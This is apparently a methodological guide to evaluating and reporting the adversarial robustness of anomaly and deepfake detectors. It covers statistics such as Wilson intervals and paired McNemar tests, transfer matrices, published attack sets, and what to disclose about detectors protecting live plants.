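An evaluator who got these results should not publish them yet. The verdict-only search beat the gradient search, which is a sign of gradient masking. Seven gradient runs also crashed, and each crash counts in the detector's favour because it leaves the anomaly unaltered. The evaluator should fix the crashes and examine the anomalies that only the verdict-only search hid.

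An evaluation should report time and queries in separate columns because neither predicts the other. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), two attacks on an image classifier each used 720 queries, but one took 95.1 seconds per image and the other 12.2 on the same hardware. A newer graphics processor cut the faster attack's time to 7.6 seconds, so the report should also name the hardware.

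The report should also include the random seeds, the code, a curve of recall against the perturbation limit, and the results for each type of anomaly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that an average does not show which inputs are easiest to attack. For example, a detector with an average recall of 14% might catch most pump faults and no valve faults. To rank several detectors, Scionis and colleagues propose measuring how far each detector's curve lies below the best robustness any of them achieves at each limit, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single limit.

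### How much the numbers can vary

The test anomalies are a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different recall. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for tests of language models, gives the usual formulas for a proportion p measured on n independent cases:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

95% interval = p ± 1.96 · standard error

With 200 anomalies and a recall of 0.14, the standard error is 0.025 and the interval is about ±0.05, or 0.09 to 0.19. If a second attack on another 200 anomalies left a recall of 0.18, the difference of 0.04 would have an uncertainty of ±0.07, so the evaluator could conclude almost nothing about which attack was stronger.

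The simple formula fails near 0 and 1. If an attack hides all 200 anomalies, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the next anomaly could not possibly be caught. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for this reason, as do the tables above. For k flagged anomalies out of n, with z = 1.96, *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) gives the formula as

centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

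half-width = z / (n + z²) · √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 )

For zero out of 200, the interval runs from 0 to 1.9%. The same calculation applies to false alarms. To support a claim that a detector flags less than 0.1% of normal inputs, an evaluator would need to test about 3,840 normal inputs without a false alarm.

All of these formulas assume independent cases, but readings from a plant are rarely independent. Suppose the 200 anomalies are ten intrusions of 20 consecutive readings each. If the detector always catches or misses a whole intrusion, the test has only ten independent results, and the uncertainty grows from ±0.05 to about ±0.2. Miller recommends a standard error that allows for such groups, and found that it was three times as large as the simple one on a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage. The WADI results come from 15 attacks and the BATADAL results from 14,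 so their recall figures are much less certain than they would be if every reading were independent.

Repeating an attack with new random seeds does not create new anomalies either. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, ran each method with three seeds, took the majority result for each image, and calculated the interval from the number of images. Taking the majority suits a comparison of attacks, but for a worst-case test the evaluator should keep the attack's best result for each image, as a white-box attacker would, and state that the attack had three tries.

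### Comparing the same anomalies in pairs

Some anomalies are easy to hide from a detector and others are hard, whatever the attack. When two attacks face the same anomalies, this variation affects both and largely cancels out of the difference. The evaluator then needs only the anomalies on which the attacks disagree. If the first attack alone hides b anomalies and the second alone hides c, the difference in recall and its standard error are

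difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

In the pumping-station example, giving the attacker the detector's training data lowered recall from 48% to 39%. Treated as separate samples, the two results differ by 9 ± 10 points, so the data may not have helped the attacker. But suppose that 30 anomalies were hidden only by the better-informed attack and 12 only by the other. The paired difference is then 9 ± 6 points, an interval that excludes zero.

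McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If neither attack were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur about 0.8% of the time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) prefers this test to comparing separate percentages because it detects smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it adds precision with no downside.

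Testing every pair of attacks means that some differences will look convincing by chance. Five attacks make ten pairs, and a simple correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by ten. The result of 0.8% would then be above the new threshold of 0.5% and no longer count as significant. An evaluator who mainly wants to know how much the training data helps an attacker should name that comparison in advance.

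Testing whether more knowledge helped the attacker is pointless for the nested worst cases, because they are constructed so that recall cannot rise as knowledge increases. The size of the fall is still informative, and recall drops by 16 ± 5 points from grey-box to white-box.

A small test in *RAID* shows why evaluations should publish individual results. HIVE, a commercial detector, recognised 60% of 50 AI-generated images before the attack and 44% afterwards. These percentages don't show how many images changed in each direction. If eight went from recognised to missed and none went the other way, chance alone would produce a change at least this large less than 1% of the time. If 18 went from recognised to missed and ten went the other way, it would do so 18% of the time. *RAID* describes these results as preliminary.

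### A transfer matrix and a published attack set

A transfer matrix shows how much a black-box result depends on the surrogate. *RAID* gives one for seven detectors, four of which are shown below: two convolutional networks (Wang and Corvi) and two detectors that use the image model CLIP (Ojha and Koutlis). Each row is the detector used to craft the altered images, and each column is the detector tested on them. The values are AUROC at an L∞ limit of 16/255, and the diagonal gives the white-box results.

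| Crafted on | Wang | Corvi | Ojha | Koutlis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Corvi | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Ojha | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Koutlis | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The six detectors other than the target | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Wang's detector would seem nearly immune to black-box attack if tested with only a CLIP-based surrogate, but defenceless if tested with Corvi's. Attacking six detectors at once was weaker against some targets than the best single surrogate, but it worked on every target in the table and doesn't require the attacker to guess what kind of network the target is.

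Random noise of the same maximum size lowered AUROC by at most 15.9%, compared with 64.8% to 86.8% for the attack, so image degradation alone did not cause the attack's drop in AUROC. The average results varied little across three random starts, with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points.

The table of clean results gives Koutlis's detector an AUROC of 0.88, but the published success rates imply a starting value of about 0.83. The clean figure probably comes from a different selection of images. The discrepancy has little effect on the conclusions, but a clean row in the matrix would have removed the doubt about the baseline.

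The researchers attacked all seven detectors together to build a public set of 216,000 altered images, using three attack methods at three limits. The set also includes the 24,000 originals. Testing a new detector on it takes less than an hour and requires no skill in designing attacks. At the middle limit, the main set lowered AUROC by 12.6% to 81.1% on nine detectors that were not used to build it.

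A poor result on the set is strong evidence of weakness, at least if the change is small enough to matter in practice, but a good result is much weaker evidence of robustness. *RAID* calls the test necessary but not sufficient. The detector that lost only 12.6% still had an AUROC of 0.75, but nobody attacked it directly. All seven detectors that the researchers attacked directly fell to 0.05 or lower.

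A fixed set of images does not change in response to the detector's output, so it cannot measure how many queries an attack needs, how many alarms it raises or the smallest change that would have worked. Once the set is public, designers can train on it, and a good score may then reflect familiarity with those images. The set will become outdated as new image generators appear. It also leaves out attacks built to survive processing. JPEG compression cut the attacks' success rate against the CLIP-based detectors at the middle limit from at least 86.5% to between 45.2% and 67.2%, but an attacker who expected compression could have designed the attack to survive it.

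Anyone who wants recall instead of AUROC can choose a threshold on the original real images and then count how many altered generated images the detector still flags.

A similar shared set of altered readings would be harder to make for industrial plants. Images share a format, but two water plants have different sensors, so altered readings from one can't be used to test a detector at the other. A shared set would work only for detectors trained on data from the same public testbed.

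### Where published guidance fits and where it doesn't

Much of the procedure above follows a checklist that Carlini and colleagues wrote for people who defend image classifiers. They warn against applying it mechanically, because a defence could pass every item and still be useless, and some of the best defences miss a few items.

The 2019 guide's main objection to testing across levels is that there is no justification for studying the weakest attacker, who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner's test of ten detectors included such an attacker, and the guide reports that they regret not explaining that it was there only to show how weak some defences were. The objection is right for a claim of robustness, but a comparison of levels still needs the weaker attacker. The evaluator should report that attacker's result only beside the white-box result.

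The guide allows a defender to keep some things secret if they are easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. A detector's threshold is easy to replace, but an attacker who can see the detector's verdicts can find it by searching. Recordings of a year's normal operation don't qualify, because they are hard to replace once they leak.

Athalye and colleagues say that in any convincing test the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. The black-box attackers in the water study had none of these. This minimum suits a product on sale better than a plant, where an evaluator can limit queries to the live system and still give the white-box attacker a private copy of the detector. Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The difference can still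 matter in a plant, so the report should state the attack time but not adjust the recall for it.

The guide includes a test that an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. This test needs adjusting because the attack may succeed by replacing the anomaly with a harmless normal input, which the validity check would then reject. The evaluator should run the test before applying the validity check, and only with an attacker who controls every input.

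According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack became popular in response to the guide, partly because it checks its own convergence. However, its gradient attacks compare the scores of several classes, so an evaluator has to adapt them to a detector that outputs a single anomaly score.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their full code and trained models. This can save other evaluators a lot of work, since Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they examined as they did evaluating them. But if a detector protects a working plant, releasing these files would give an attacker the white-box access that the test only assumed. Researchers can run a white-box test without publishing the detector's parameters.

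*RAID* justifies releasing its images on the grounds that they introduce no new attack method. A stronger reason is that an altered image is useful only to someone who wants to spread that image. But altered readings that hide a pump failure at a named plant could be used directly against that plant. Maloyan publishes results but withholds ready-made attack tools, which is sensible when the systems under test are in use.

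Evaluators can publish most of what others need to check their results while revealing little about a live system. A file that records whether the detector flagged the altered version of each numbered anomaly under each attack contains no altered readings, but is enough to recalculate the worst case, the intervals and the paired comparisons. Evaluators can also publish the access table and the attack settings, and release working code for a public testbed so that others can check the method there. They can share the live system's parameters, threshold, sensor names and altered inputs privately with the operator and an independent reviewer.

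Withholding details makes most sense while the operator is fixing the problem. Retraining a model or moving a threshold may take days, but authenticating every sensor in a plant could take years. Withholding everything for that long would leave other operators of the same detector unaware of the risk, so the evaluator should still announce the type of weakness and the recall under attack.
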